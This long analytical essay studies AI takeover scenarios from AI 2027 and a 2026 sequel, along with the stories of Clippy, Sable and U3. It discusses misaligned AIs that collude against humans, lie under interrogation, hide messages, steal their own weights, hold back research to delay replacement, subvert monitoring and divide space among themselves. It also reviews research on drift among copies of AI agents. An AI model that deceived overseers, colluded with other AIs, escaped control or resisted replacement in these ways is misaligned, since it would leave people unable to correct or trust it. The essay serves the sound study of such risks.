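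Taking advice is safer than copying circuits, but it carries a similar danger. In September, Agent-4's main task is to ensure that OpenBrain's next models serve Agent-4 and not the company. A month later it is helping Deep-1, a less capable AI, redesign itself, and Deep-1 would find it very hard to check whether the improvements did anything else. If Agent-4 did the same thing again, Deep-2 would serve Agent-4 and the two AIs would really be one agent, so Agent-4 would get 75 percent of space. The scenario doesn't consider this possibility. Steven's reply about who controls DeepCent's servers explains why Agent-4 couldn't seize power openly, but not why it would leave Deep-1's goals alone.

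### Which events reduce the number of AIs

The agent count starts at four, one for each company's leading AI, if we treat a company's successive models as a single party.

| Time | Event | Leading AIs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | The race reaches superhuman AI research | Agent-4, Neuro-3, Elara-3, Deep-1 |
| Early October | Agent-4 and Deep-1 join forces | The same four |
| October | Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph | Agent-4, Elara-3, Deep-1 |
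| Late October | America shuts down Agent-4 and DeepCent freezes it | The same three, with Agent-4 in hiding |
| November | Agent-4 publishes its weights | The same three |
| 2028 | Consensus-1 starts enforcing the deal | Agent-4, Elara-3, Deep-2 and Consensus-1 |

The only event that permanently removes an AI is the merger of two companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris, after a whistleblower reveals the evidence against Agent-4. Neuro-3 then disappears from the story without protest, although its developers couldn't rule out that it was hiding its misalignment. The scenario describes only Agent-4 as having long-term goals that it knows conflict with its makers', which would explain why Neuro-3 behaves differently. But if several companies are equally close to building such an AI, we should expect more than one of these AIs to try to escape.

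In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain instead absorbs its rivals. The sale ends OpenBrain's independent line of models, including Agent-3, which tests suggest may also be misaligned. By then Agent-4 no longer depends on OpenBrain's chips. It publishes its weights on 5 November, contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and claims that America shut it down for refusing to help it dominate the world.

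America responds with sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4 and offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, reject the offer and start using Agent-4 instead. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups so that governments will need its help to fight them. If the goals of its scattered copies drifted apart, the December deal would need many more signatories.

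### Dividing space three ways

Agent-4 and Deep-2 think they have a 10 percent chance of taking over, mostly by turning countries against each other. Their position will get worse as Elara-3 improves, so they act quickly. In early December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons to stop American AI development. Elara-3 advises the White House to respond with restraint. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and the two AIs conclude that they probably can't provoke a world war. They contact Elara-3 directly and offer a deal.

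Deep-2 and Agent-4 don't care much about Earth, so Elara-3 can do what it wants there. In return they want most of the rest of the universe. The three AIs settle on 50 percent of space for Deep-2, 25 percent for Agent-4 and 25 percent for Elara-3, which will manage its share on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two tell their governments only about a treaty to limit AI.

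The pair have an obvious reason to accept, since they exchange a 10 percent chance of everything for a guaranteed 75 percent of space. Their rivals' acceptance is harder to explain. If America had a 90 percent chance of winning a war that did no damage, and Americans valued space in proportion to its size, they should never give up more than 10 percent. Steven's explanation is that war would kill many people and that Elara-3, like the humans it represents, would accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of losing everything.

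Accepting the deal makes sense if people care much more about Earth than about distant galaxies. If a war did no damage, the deal would be better than war only if people valued Earth plus a quarter of space at least 90 percent as much as Earth plus all of it. If a war destroyed a third of what the winner valued, that threshold would fall to 60 percent. Both valuations seem plausible for most people alive today, but they fit poorly with the regret expressed at the end of the scenario that humanity has lost three quarters of its potential.

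Elara-3's offer still looks high, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 would also have gained from 25 percent. The scenario doesn't describe the negotiations, so it is unclear why Elara-3 didn't offer less. Its best explanation for the pair's bargaining strength is that they are willing to fight against bad odds. If they do nothing, a much stronger Elara-3 will soon make them irrelevant, so they have little to lose by fighting. Agent-5 is in the opposite position in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where it benefits from waiting and has good reason to be cautious.

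An AI Futures Project reader pointed out that the two AIs have to prove they have weapons before Elara-3 will take them seriously, which conflicts with keeping the weapons secret. Steven replied that the two AIs plan to attack immediately if the talks fail, so Elara-3 would have little time to use what it learned. This answer is reasonable but works only for a party ready to strike at once. Elara-3 might also try to drag out the negotiations, since it would grow stronger every week.

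The space at stake may also be worth less, or take longer to reach, than the AIs assume. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by its researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of near-light-speed spacecraft and similar technology often rest only on AI getting more capable, without serious analysis of how hard they are to build. If settling the galaxy proved very slow, an AI that cared about the near future would want a share of Earth, and humans would have to concede more to satisfy it.

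### Why mutual dependence isn't enough for the second deal

Agent-4 and Deep-2 could rely on their need for each other, but the deal with Elara-3 has no such mutual need to rely on. Elara-3 could become superintelligent and get rid of both, or the pair could develop a decisive weapon, though Steven considers this less likely. The three AIs therefore need a commitment mechanism that will hold even when one side gets much stronger. They design Consensus-1 to enforce the public treaty on AI and, secretly, their division of space. Steven compares it to a government that people accept because it stops their neighbours from stealing from them.

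Under the treaty, Consensus-1 protects Agent-4 from its ally Deep-2 as well as from America. Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because they have a common enemy, so their partnership would be weakest just after they had won. If they had taken over the world together, nothing would have forced Deep-2 to give Agent-4 its third.

As in the slowdown ending, the enforcer has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and those chips must be unable to run anything else. Replacing the existing chips takes almost a year in this scenario because the robot economy hasn't taken off yet. For the first few months, the countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model on them. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5 percent. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the servers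 let inspectors check that nobody is training AI. The first new chips arrive in the spring of 2028, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

This interim period is the weakest part of the deal. The shutdown mainly deprives America of its growing lead, because America has the most chips. Agent-4 has helped terrorist groups begin making dangerous viruses, and a hidden stock of viruses is much harder to find than a datacenter. The scenario relies on mass surveillance to prevent Agent-4 from making more viruses, and its author admits that all the interim checks work only because people invested in them beforehand.

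Agent-4's published weights are another gap. One reader worried that a single researcher with older chips might improve a public model until it resembled Agent-4, and asked whether an agreement to stop AI development could ever work. In this scenario the researcher could start from Agent-4 itself, because copies remain on file-sharing networks and no treaty can remove them all. A few copies wouldn't threaten Consensus-1 much, but one that improved in secret for a year might.

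Readers also asked why other countries would sign a treaty that seemed to give up America's advantage for nothing. Steven answered that they would otherwise face war or American superintelligence, and that several superhumanly persuasive AIs would all urge them to accept. The second reason depends on his choice to make the AIs more persuasive than they are in *AI 2027*. The first is more convincing because it would apply even if the AIs were only as persuasive as ordinary diplomats.

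### Would misaligned AIs take each other's side?

The scenario gives two particular AIs a reason to cooperate against humans. An older forum essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that misaligned AIs would tend to do this in general. It responds to the hope that we could control AIs by playing them off against each other, perhaps by rewarding one for exposing another. This hope rests on the idea that AIs that don't share our goals probably don't share each other's either.

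The essay begins with three arguments that AI safety researchers often make for how AIs could cooperate. Very good reasoners might come to think alike, so each could predict the others and join a conspiracy without discussing it. AIs that can write down their own goals could hand everything to a joint successor. They could also hide messages in ordinary text that only a superintelligence would notice. The essay accepts all three as plausible but unnecessary for cooperation, because powerful groups that hate each other already cooperate against weaker ones. It attributes this to the powerful talking to each other more often, and with better understanding, than they talk to the weak.

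Its main illustration is a pre-industrial tribe visited by two rival industrial nations. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in exchange for protection. The offer is attractive at first, but the two nations meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and at one of these meetings a diplomat hints at the offer to win a small argument. The other nation becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the offer less valuable. After a few more meetings both nations know about the plan, and the targeted nation offers its rival a better deal. Nobody set out to exclude the tribe, but it couldn't defend its interests at meetings it didn't attend.

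One commenter replied that colonial powers had in fact mostly competed with each other, and that some tribes did better than others depending on which power they sided with. The commenter cited the Cherokee, who fared better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The essay's author asked how often the colonised gained from playing both sides. Both points can be true, since the colonisers' rivalry gave the weaker side some room to bargain, though seldom enough to keep its land.

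The same commenter argued that AIs partly aligned with humans would form a coalition around that shared interest, and that the misaligned ones would unite only in response. The commenter compared this to the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan were allies of necessity and would almost certainly have fought each other after a victory. The 2026 scenario follows this pattern closely, with Elara-3 and America on one side and Agent-4 and Deep-2 on the other. Steven thinks Elara-3 benefits from America's chips and from not having to maintain a false story, while its opponents benefit from being able to break laws and cause harm without asking anyone for permission.

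Another commenter doubted that AIs would be able to conspire. Companies could use an AI as a service that handles one request at a time and then forgets it. Such an AI would assess a patient's treatment and, a moment later, the safety of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would also have no spare computing time for negotiations. This seems to me a serious objection to the essay's argument from communication, but it depends on companies accepting those limits. In the scenario, Deep-1 runs most of DeepCent, and an AI that forgot everything after each request would be of little use in that job.

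The scenario includes two attempts to use one AI against another. DeepCent asks Deep-1 to examine Agent-4, and the two misaligned AIs become allies. In America, the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Officials separate the copies doing the testing from the rest of their collectives, and the AIs run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records and tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious, so the officials can only conclude that Agent-4 is "more likely than not" to be misaligned. They shut it down anyway. Steven chose both results, so they are not evidence about real AIs, but they illustrate that the method might work only if one of the two AIs is honest and the humans are willing to act on an uncertain answer.

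The final deal, too, only partly fits the essay's picture of AIs uniting against humans. The Americans get Earth and a quarter of space because they have an honest AI at the negotiations that reports back to them. The Chinese government and Agent-4's host countries trust AIs that are bargaining for themselves. In the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes.

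### Why Consensus-1 came back

Steven was surprised that a story with such a different middle ended so much like the slowdown ending. He had first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations. Both "ran into various problems", which he doesn't describe. He isn't sure whether he lacked imagination or whether the similarity reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

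Those problems would be some evidence that real AIs would need an enforcer if the alliance kept collapsing without one because one AI always had a reason to attack. If the alliance instead kept producing more possibilities than he could follow, they would show only that scenarios are hard to write. An unenforced alliance could break down in any month, and the writer has to decide each time whether it does. Consensus-1 removes most of those decisions and lets the story move on to the following decades in a few paragraphs.

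This kind of convenience influenced at least one choice, since Steven let the deal hold partly because that branch was easier to model. This is in tension with his statement that he considers these events the most likely, although he may mean the general course of the story rather than every turn.

The two stories are not independent, so the return of Consensus-1 is weak evidence. Bargaining theory provides a stronger argument for an enforcer, because Fearon's commitment problem arises for AIs as well as states. The needs of storytelling also don't seem to make mergers in particular more likely, since no AIs merge with each other in this scenario.

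Kokotajlo found the sequence of crises followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He took it seriously anyway because similar things often happen in the group's wargames, though the players may also want a satisfying ending. He suggested that America might instead have kept racing and "won everything", or that a third world war might actually have started. In either case, the three AIs would have had no reason to build Consensus-1.

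## Splits within one AI: Agent-4's locked memory and its successor

In the 2026 scenario, copies of Agent-4 run in more than a dozen countries but take a single share of space. *AI 2027* also assumes that the 300,000 copies at OpenBrain all want the same thing, and its race ending depends on this. If half of them had wanted something different, Agent-5 would have answered to two groups, and either group could have reported the other to the humans.

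### Why Agent-4 counts as one party

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the assumption mainly on how alike the copies are. The 300,000 employees of a large company each have their own family and bank account, whereas the copies all start from the same weights. Likeness isn't enough by itself, since large organisations built from the earlier Agent-2 don't work very well in the story. Agent-4 has more practice, because OpenBrain trains it by setting giant virtual corporations of its copies to work on long, difficult tasks. The habits that help a large group succeed therefore become part of every copy.

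The copies also don't mind shutdown, so they lack the reasons an employee who fears dismissal has to hide mistakes, hoard information and undermine colleagues. When two copies disagree about an experiment, the one whose view is rejected can be shut down without losing anything it cares about.

Finally, the copies share memories. Current AI agents mostly keep notes in text, but Agent-4 stores its long-term memories as bundles of numbers that its copies can use directly and people can't read. This lets one copy use what another has learned without a conversation. The memories are split among multiple banks. Some serve a single task, and others serve all the agents that work for one person, one company or one type of job, such as programming. The copies that guard OpenBrain's network could therefore remember different things from those that design its next model.

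Kokotajlo and colleagues think the collective's subdivisions seek influence partly because those that don't tend to lose out to other subdivisions.

### The locked memory bank

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks its shared memory. Its half a million instances now have to send each other English messages on Slack, and weaker models are fast enough to read all of them. Agent-4 has already told OpenBrain many lies, and instances that can't look up what the others said have to invent new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team uses these new lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain's earlier lie detectors raised so many false alarms that the company ignored them.

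The researchers then isolate some copies completely. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research into how neural networks work inside. All claim that the techniques are too complicated for humans and give explanations that nobody can follow. When the researchers, who now include several dozen outside experts, ask about the details, the versions contradict each other. Using the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved how to read a network's internals and has hidden the solution so that it can make the next AI serve Agent-4. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

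No copy betrays another in this episode. Police question suspects separately in the hope that one will inform on the other for a lighter sentence, or that their stories won't match. A copy that doesn't mind shutdown has no reason to inform in exchange for leniency, so the researchers can rely only on mismatched stories. Each copy wants to give the same answer as the others and doesn't care which answer it is, but it has to guess what they will choose.

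The obvious answer to the general question is "you wouldn't understand." Refusing to reply would look suspicious and telling the truth would reveal the secret, but this excuse is plausible because some of the research really is too difficult for people. Each version can find it by asking itself what it would say, since the others think in much the same way. But if a researcher asks why a particular experiment failed, there are many possible lies and no reason to prefer one.

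As a made-up example, if five versions each choose the obvious excuse with a probability of 95 percent, all five give it about 77 percent of the time. If they have to make up a detail and ten lies seem equally good, all five choose the same one once in 10,000 times. Honest copies avoid this problem because they can report what happened.

The versions of Agent-4 in the story can invent different lies because they come from different weeks, and the one from two weeks ago can't know which lies Agent-4 has told since. Identical copies with the same input can also give different answers, unless they choose their words without any randomness. Any early difference tends to grow, because each new lie has to fit the previous ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the researchers might also alter the weights slightly, in a partly random way.

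OpenBrain uses a milder version of this method on Agent-3 in the spring of 2027. A supervisor gives Agent-3 an experiment, erases its memory and presents the same problem with a different framing. If the results differ, the supervisor reports this to a human.

Agent-4's copies could have prepared for an interrogation by agreeing on a rule for choosing lies, such as always blaming the first piece of equipment in alphabetical order, or by agreeing to say they didn't remember. A patient questioner would probably find a question the rule didn't cover, and a rule that ignores the facts would eventually contradict the company's records. But interrogation should work best against an AI that doesn't expect it, and future models may well have read *AI 2027*.

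### A century without factions

In the race ending, the memory stays open and the collective has time to develop its own politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Agent-4's copies live through about a decade of history in two months, long enough for new ideas to spread and evolve. At Agent-5's speed, six months amount to a century. They add in a footnote that institutions can rise and fall in that time and new ideologies can form.

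None of this changes the plot. The Agent-5 that gives way to Consensus-1 in 2029 still has the aim it started with in 2027, and no group within it opposes the deal or offers to help the humans. A collective would stay this united only if several conditions held.

A global memory bank that passes each new idea to all 400,000 instances makes a split less likely, because no group can develop a doctrine in private. But the collective's goals could still change, since a bad idea can also reach every copy. Suppose each copy's outlook drifts at random. If the copies drift separately, they grow apart, but their average typically moves only about one six-hundredth as far as a single copy, because the differences mostly cancel out. If they all learn from one memory, they could stay in perfect agreement and still drift as far as a single copy would alone.

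Agent-5 also has copies that can't share everything they know. These copies handle classified government information in small clusters on specially secured computers, and they are trained to keep secrets. Agent-5 builds in hidden ways for them to pass on anything crucial. Still, a faction seems most likely to start in a group that has its own training and information the others lack.

The copies would also have to agree on what they want, and Agent-4's many drives can conflict. Copies that work in security might come to care most about avoiding discovery, while copies that run experiments care most about results. They could then disagree about whether to run a faster experiment that increased the risk of exposure, and each group could claim to speak for the real Agent-4, much as religious movements often split over how to interpret a text that both sides accept. Agent-5 has only one aim,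 so it should have fewer such conflicts, but it still has to interpret what Agent-4 would want.

Agent-4's goals are a guess. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that he and his co-authors gave only "maybe 10% or 20%" probability to the kind of goal they chose, in which an AI comes to value things like knowledge and power for their own sake. An AI with different goals might be more or less likely to split.

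Something also has to keep dissenters from gaining influence. A virtual corporation whose departments sabotage each other will fail its training tasks, so training should favour copies that cooperate. But departments that look after themselves also do better than those that don't. While OpenBrain is training and judging Agent-4, the pressure to succeed as a group is strong. Once Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computing power and has subverted the monitoring, only outside threats such as DeepCent-2 still put pressure on the collective to avoid infighting, while its departments can keep competing.

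The best argument for lasting unity is that Agent-5 could deliberately remove factions. It understands its own workings, so it could regularly inspect its copies and replace any that had drifted with fresh ones. The copies being replaced would not object. No human party or church has been able to do this. But somebody would have to decide which copies had drifted and which had learned something useful, and a faction that controlled the inspections could use them to remove all copies outside it.

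### Do copies of present models drift apart?

Researchers can already observe some of this in AI agents, which can run for weeks and keep notes between tasks. A model's behaviour can change even without notes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's beliefs can shift as it reads and talks, without changing its weights. Two copies that spend a day on different documents may therefore end up disagreeing.

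Memory makes such changes last. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a society of fifty agents with memories and no set goal. When the researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversations and restarted the society, the swapped memories influenced what each agent did next. Agents write memories in keeping with their own personas, so the two are hard to separate, but experience alone was enough to change an agent's behaviour. In all ten runs, the agents mixed widely at first and ended up in a small number of lasting pairs. These pairs are far from being factions, but they show that agents free to talk to anyone don't necessarily keep talking to everyone.

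*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents over several months to see whether they became individuals. In early April their independent work was almost impossible to tell apart. The differences peaked in mid-May and remained well above their starting level through June, but the agents continued to sound alike in the shared chat. The comparison is imperfect because only two pairs of agents ran on the same model, and the researchers adjusted the system partway through because the agents started so little on their own. But the models already differed in April, so differences between them don't easily explain why the gap grew. If Agent-4 behaved this way, OpenBrain could read every Slack message, see a single personality and miss that the copies had begun to work towards different things.

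*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) cites work by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami in which initially identical agents developed different behaviour and personalities by talking in a group. It also cites a study in which agents formed opinions that could override the identities their designers had given them.

Varied experience seems to speed this up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents drifted from their original behaviour at a rate proportional to the variance of their experience. The drift became significant after about 1,000 interactions, which the survey gives as a rough order of magnitude. If an interaction would take a person five minutes, a copy of Agent-4 working at fifty times human speed would reach 1,000 in less than two hours. A much more capable model might drift more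 slowly, but it would have to be far more stable to stay the same for a decade.

A shared memory can also drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes can gradually change their meaning, for example by recording a preference as stronger or weaker than it was. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models without a memory never behaved unsafely on one set of tests, but some did once they could draw on past experience. In one scenario the change came abruptly after a particular incident, whereas the damage from changing the model itself built up gradually.

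Bad habits can also spread between agents. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how agents can learn from experience that breaking rules benefits them, and how others can then copy them. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) summarises an experiment in which six agents kept their identities and memories in text files, and unsafe instructions and confusion about identity spread between them. In a collective, such imitation would tend to prevent splits, but it would unite the copies around whatever worked, which need not be what Agent-4 originally wanted.

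However, *Drift No More?* (2025) treats a model's drift during a long conversation as something that can settle at a stable level instead of growing indefinitely. Models also differ in how easily they recover. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) had agents debate in relationships that encouraged agreement. Once GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had departed from their usual behaviour, they often stayed away from it for many turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 often returned partway. The departures tended to last longer when the agents expected a future relationship than when they had a past one. The members of an Agent-4 department likewise expect to work together for years of subjective time.

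I think these studies make it hard to assume that copies with the same weights will stay alike. They provide much less evidence that copies would turn against each other, because they mostly measure behaviour and opinions, and current agents may not have stable goals to disagree about. Most of the agents studied kept the same weights throughout, so clearing their memories should undo much of the change. Training copies separately is a more serious threat to unity, as with Deep-1 and Agent-4 in the 2026 scenario.

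### Agent-4 builds its replacement

A successor could divide Agent-4 in a way everyday work would not, because the copies would have to agree on what to preserve. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research that distinguishes six things an AI can identify with: its weights, a single instance, the collective, its lineage, its character, or the wider system it operates in. A copy that identified with its weights would lose everything when Agent-5 took over, while one that identified with its lineage might see Agent-5 as its own future. In *AI 2027*, all the copies seem to identify with the collective, which replaces itself without disagreement.

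Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 to an adult who was raised in a religion and no longer believes in it, where the religion is the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its models. Agent-5 is like that adult's child, raised without the religion. The comparison explains why Agent-5 ignores the Spec, but children also disappoint their parents, so Agent-5 could turn out differently from what Agent-4 intended.

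Agent-4's conflicting drives make a split more likely. Suppose some copies want power so that they can do research, while others want to do research because it brings power. Both groups need more chips, so they can work together for a long time. But Agent-5 has to work out what a world that is safe for Agent-4 would look like, and it may have to favour one group, which would give the other a reason to oppose it. Some copies of Agent-4 could do so because OpenBrain still uses them to monitor Agent-5, but in the scenario they collude with it instead.

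Agent-4 can't solve the problem by copying its drives into Agent-5. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that a goal such as gaining power refers to whoever has the goal. An Agent-5 with a copy of that goal would want power for itself, and might take it from Agent-4. Agent-4 therefore needs to build a successor whose goal is about Agent-4, and to be sure that it has done so.

Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 well enough between October and November 2027. Gatlen's intuitive estimates are a 7.4 percent chance that it succeeds within a month and a 21.3 percent chance that it believes it has. If Agent-4 always recognises a real success, these figures imply that its belief would be mistaken about two thirds of the time, and in those cases it would create a rival by accident.

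If Agent-4 doubts its alignment work, it should want to delay. Gatlen expects it to work slightly below its real ability on capabilities research while it tries to solve alignment. It might even let a flaw develop in Agent-5, report the flaw to OpenBrain and propose a small amount of research to fix it. Gatlen gives a 58.2 percent chance that this kind of sabotage would cause a delay of three months or more if Agent-4 doesn't trust its alignment work. Combined with the earlier estimate, this gives about a 46 percent chance of a long delay. Gatlen thinks a delay could lead to better outcomes, though Agent-4 would also use the time to make its successor more loyal.

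*AI 2027* accepts part of this argument, since its Agent-4 already holds back research that would lead to its replacement. Lifland told AXRP that Agent-4 didn't have much room to do this. He also argued that it has a far better chance of solving alignment than human researchers did, because it puts in at least 1,000 times as much high-quality thinking. The advantage in total labor is even larger, since 300,000 copies at sixty times human speed do nearly two million times as much work as OpenBrain's ten or so alignment researchers. But many copies have other jobs, and all of them have to wait for experiments to finish.

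Extra effort helps Agent-4 design a loyal successor, but it also has to check the result, and Agent-5 is smarter than Agent-4. OpenBrain failed at this kind of check. Agent-4 has one important advantage, because it makes Agent-5 by untangling its own circuits. Lifland mentioned that a mind could keep its goals more easily by changing itself gradually and checking each step, but he wasn't sure that this applied to the scenario. The description of Agent-5 seems to fit the idea fairly well, but simplifying a tangle of drives means deciding which ones matter, and Agent-4 has put that decision off.

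Suppose Agent-4 thinks that a successor built today has a 60 percent chance of being loyal and that waiting another month would raise this to 70 percent. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the risk of losing everything during that month is below about 14 percent. In October 2027 the risk is probably higher, because the committee has only narrowly voted to keep using Agent-4, and DeepCent is close enough behind that a three-month delay could give it the lead.

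An AI that can neither trust nor delay its successor has a reason to escape, and Lifland thinks it may be the strongest one. A united Agent-4 would have to choose between escaping and building Agent-5. If its copies disagreed about whether Agent-5 would be loyal, some might keep building it while others smuggled out Agent-4's weights, and OpenBrain would then be dealing with two parties.

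## Stories of one AI that copies itself: Clippy, Sable and U3

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 never needs to smuggle out its weights, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more power. In three other well-known stories, a single AI takes over by copying itself or seizing its developer's computers, and no other AI shares its power.

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story that uses only kinds of neural networks and scaling effects that researchers already knew about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for a ban on research into more capable AI. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), by Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about an AI called U3.

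### Clippy: from one copy to a billion

A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook starts an overnight training run of HQU, an AI that evolves by earning rewards on a huge variety of tasks. During the night, HQU realises that it is an agent in a world and that its reward is software it could take over. It has also read an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips, and notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. At first HQU sees only a 0.001 percent chance that it is Clippy, but even this small chance affects its choices because an AI that seized the computers could set its own reward as high as it liked. HQU then treats its own suspicious behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy.

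HQU breaks into a badly written website and copies itself onto the server. The copy, now called Clippy, can't tell whether anyone has noticed. If nobody has, hiding for years would be the better plan, but there is only one Clippy and a single blow would destroy it, so it moves fast. Within days it exploits a flawed cryptocurrency, spends several hundred million dollars on rented chips, finds a bug in Linux and spreads to about a billion devices.

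Clippy's copies aren't identical. Phones run very small versions that Clippy has trained for special purposes, and larger versions direct them. Clippy also retrains some copies on everything that a president or another powerful person has said online, then practises on these doubles until it finds a message that will fool the real person. The doubles control nothing, so a double that took the president's side couldn't act on it.

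All the copies pursue the same plan. Branwen doesn't explain why, except by describing HQU's attitude to its training: "The reward is the reward." The escape suggests that HQU doesn't mind which copy collects the reward. The training episode in which HQU copies itself out ends with a reward of zero, and the original HQU plays no further part in the story. An AI that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to send out a copy to collect a bigger reward.

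The same question comes up when Clippy replaces itself. Its copies train a much larger AI, Clippy2, from scratch in a few days, and a thousand instances of Clippy2 take over. The new instances pity the old version for its stupidity, but none of the old copies worries that Clippy2 might want something else. They probably should, because HQU turned into Clippy through a lucky breakthrough and a particular web page, and a new training run could easily turn out differently. Even if any capable AI that learns from rewards ends up wanting to control its reward, each Clippy2 might want a high reward on its own machine, which would give the thousand instances a reason to fight over the machines.

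### Sable: loyalty planted in advance

Galvanic, the fictional company that builds Sable, has it work on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. AI in Context, which retold the story in a 40-minute video, quotes the book's description of this stage as "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". The video replaced the single mind with many separate copies, partly to make Sable more like current AI systems. Separate copies are harder to keep loyal because they do not share every thought.

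In the book, Sable also soon has to deal with separate copies of itself. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, Sable expects Galvanic to train it further on the results of the overnight run, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and the training strengthens them in all its future copies. When Galvanic sells Sable to large companies a few days later, the copies on their networks "remember" the plan and begin to coordinate. Agent-4's copies had no such plan when OpenBrain isolated them, so they contradicted each other under questioning.

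Sable then steals its own weights and runs an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. This copy coordinates all the others. It wants to become smarter, but it faces the same alignment problem as its makers. Further training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model the company is about to release to the public, with weights it chose.

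If Sable can't safely retrain itself, it's unclear how it can be sure that Sable-mini will be loyal. The best answer is that a mistake would matter less, because Sable-mini is weaker and Sable can keep watching it. That answer doesn't work for another AI that Sable builds, which is better than Sable at biomedicine but deliberately damaged so that it follows orders. This AI has no plans of its own, but it might follow a human's orders just as readily if someone got hold of it.

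Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands how its own mind works. It writes a more intelligent version of itself with the same memories and preferences, and that version does the same. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made the story slow. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable could plausibly have reached superintelligence that way. Sable would then have had to solve its alignment problem much sooner or risk creating a successor with different goals.

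### U3: control from inside the company

Clymer's story covers about two years from early 2025. U3 is the far more powerful successor of AIs that could already operate computers, and its training involves repeated self-improvement. It quickly automates its company's research. Some people worry about its alignment and nobody can understand its thoughts, but the company continues because it is competing with other companies and countries. U3 pretends to cooperate while it becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure.

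An AI in this position is better placed than Clippy or Sable to control its copies, because it can decide how many run, what they remember and who retrains them. It is more vulnerable before it gains control. If every round of training can change an AI's goals, as Sable fears, U3's goals are whichever ones it had when it became able to protect them. Earlier versions with different goals would have lost the chance to preserve them.

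### Would separated copies stay on one side?

Copies of an AI have an advantage over other allies because they start with the same goals. They reason in the same way, so each can often predict what the others will do without asking. If their goal is about the state of the world, they have no reason to quarrel over which copy benefits.

The last point depends on how the goal refers to the AI that has it. In an earlier chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Mink, a chatbot that its makers train to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, as Astral Codex Ten describes it in a review, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat with it day and night. The same sentence would describe the goals of two copies of this Mink, but each copy would want the captives to talk to it and not to the other. If Mink wanted as many delighted conversations as possible, no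 matter who took part, two copies would have nothing to fight about.

Suppose X and Y are copies of one AI, in different datacenters with 50 chips each. X finds a way to attack Y with a 90 percent chance of winning. The fight would destroy 20 of the 100 chips, and the winner would get the other 80. The table shows what each option is worth to X if X wants chips for itself, and if X wants as many chips as possible used for research, whoever owns them.

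| What X does | Value if X wants chips for itself | Value if X wants chips doing research |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Y alone | 50 | 100 |
| Attacks Y | 72 | 80 |
| Shuts down and gives Y its chips | 0 | 100 |

If X wants chips for itself, it attacks Y. Y would do the same in its place, so both have to spend resources on defence. If X wants the research done, attacking only destroys chips, and X would prefer to shut down if Y could get slightly more work out of them. Judged by what an AI would do if it could get away with it, X and Y are two agents in the first case even while they cooperate, and one agent in the second even if they never exchange a message.

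Most real goals would probably be mixed. Suppose X gives some weight to its own chips and the rest to the total. In this example, it attacks only if the weight on its own chips is above about 48 percent. But if the attack destroyed only 2 chips, a weight of 5 percent would be enough. An AI could perhaps take over a datacenter with a stolen password and damage almost nothing, so even a slight preference for itself could lead one copy to attack another.

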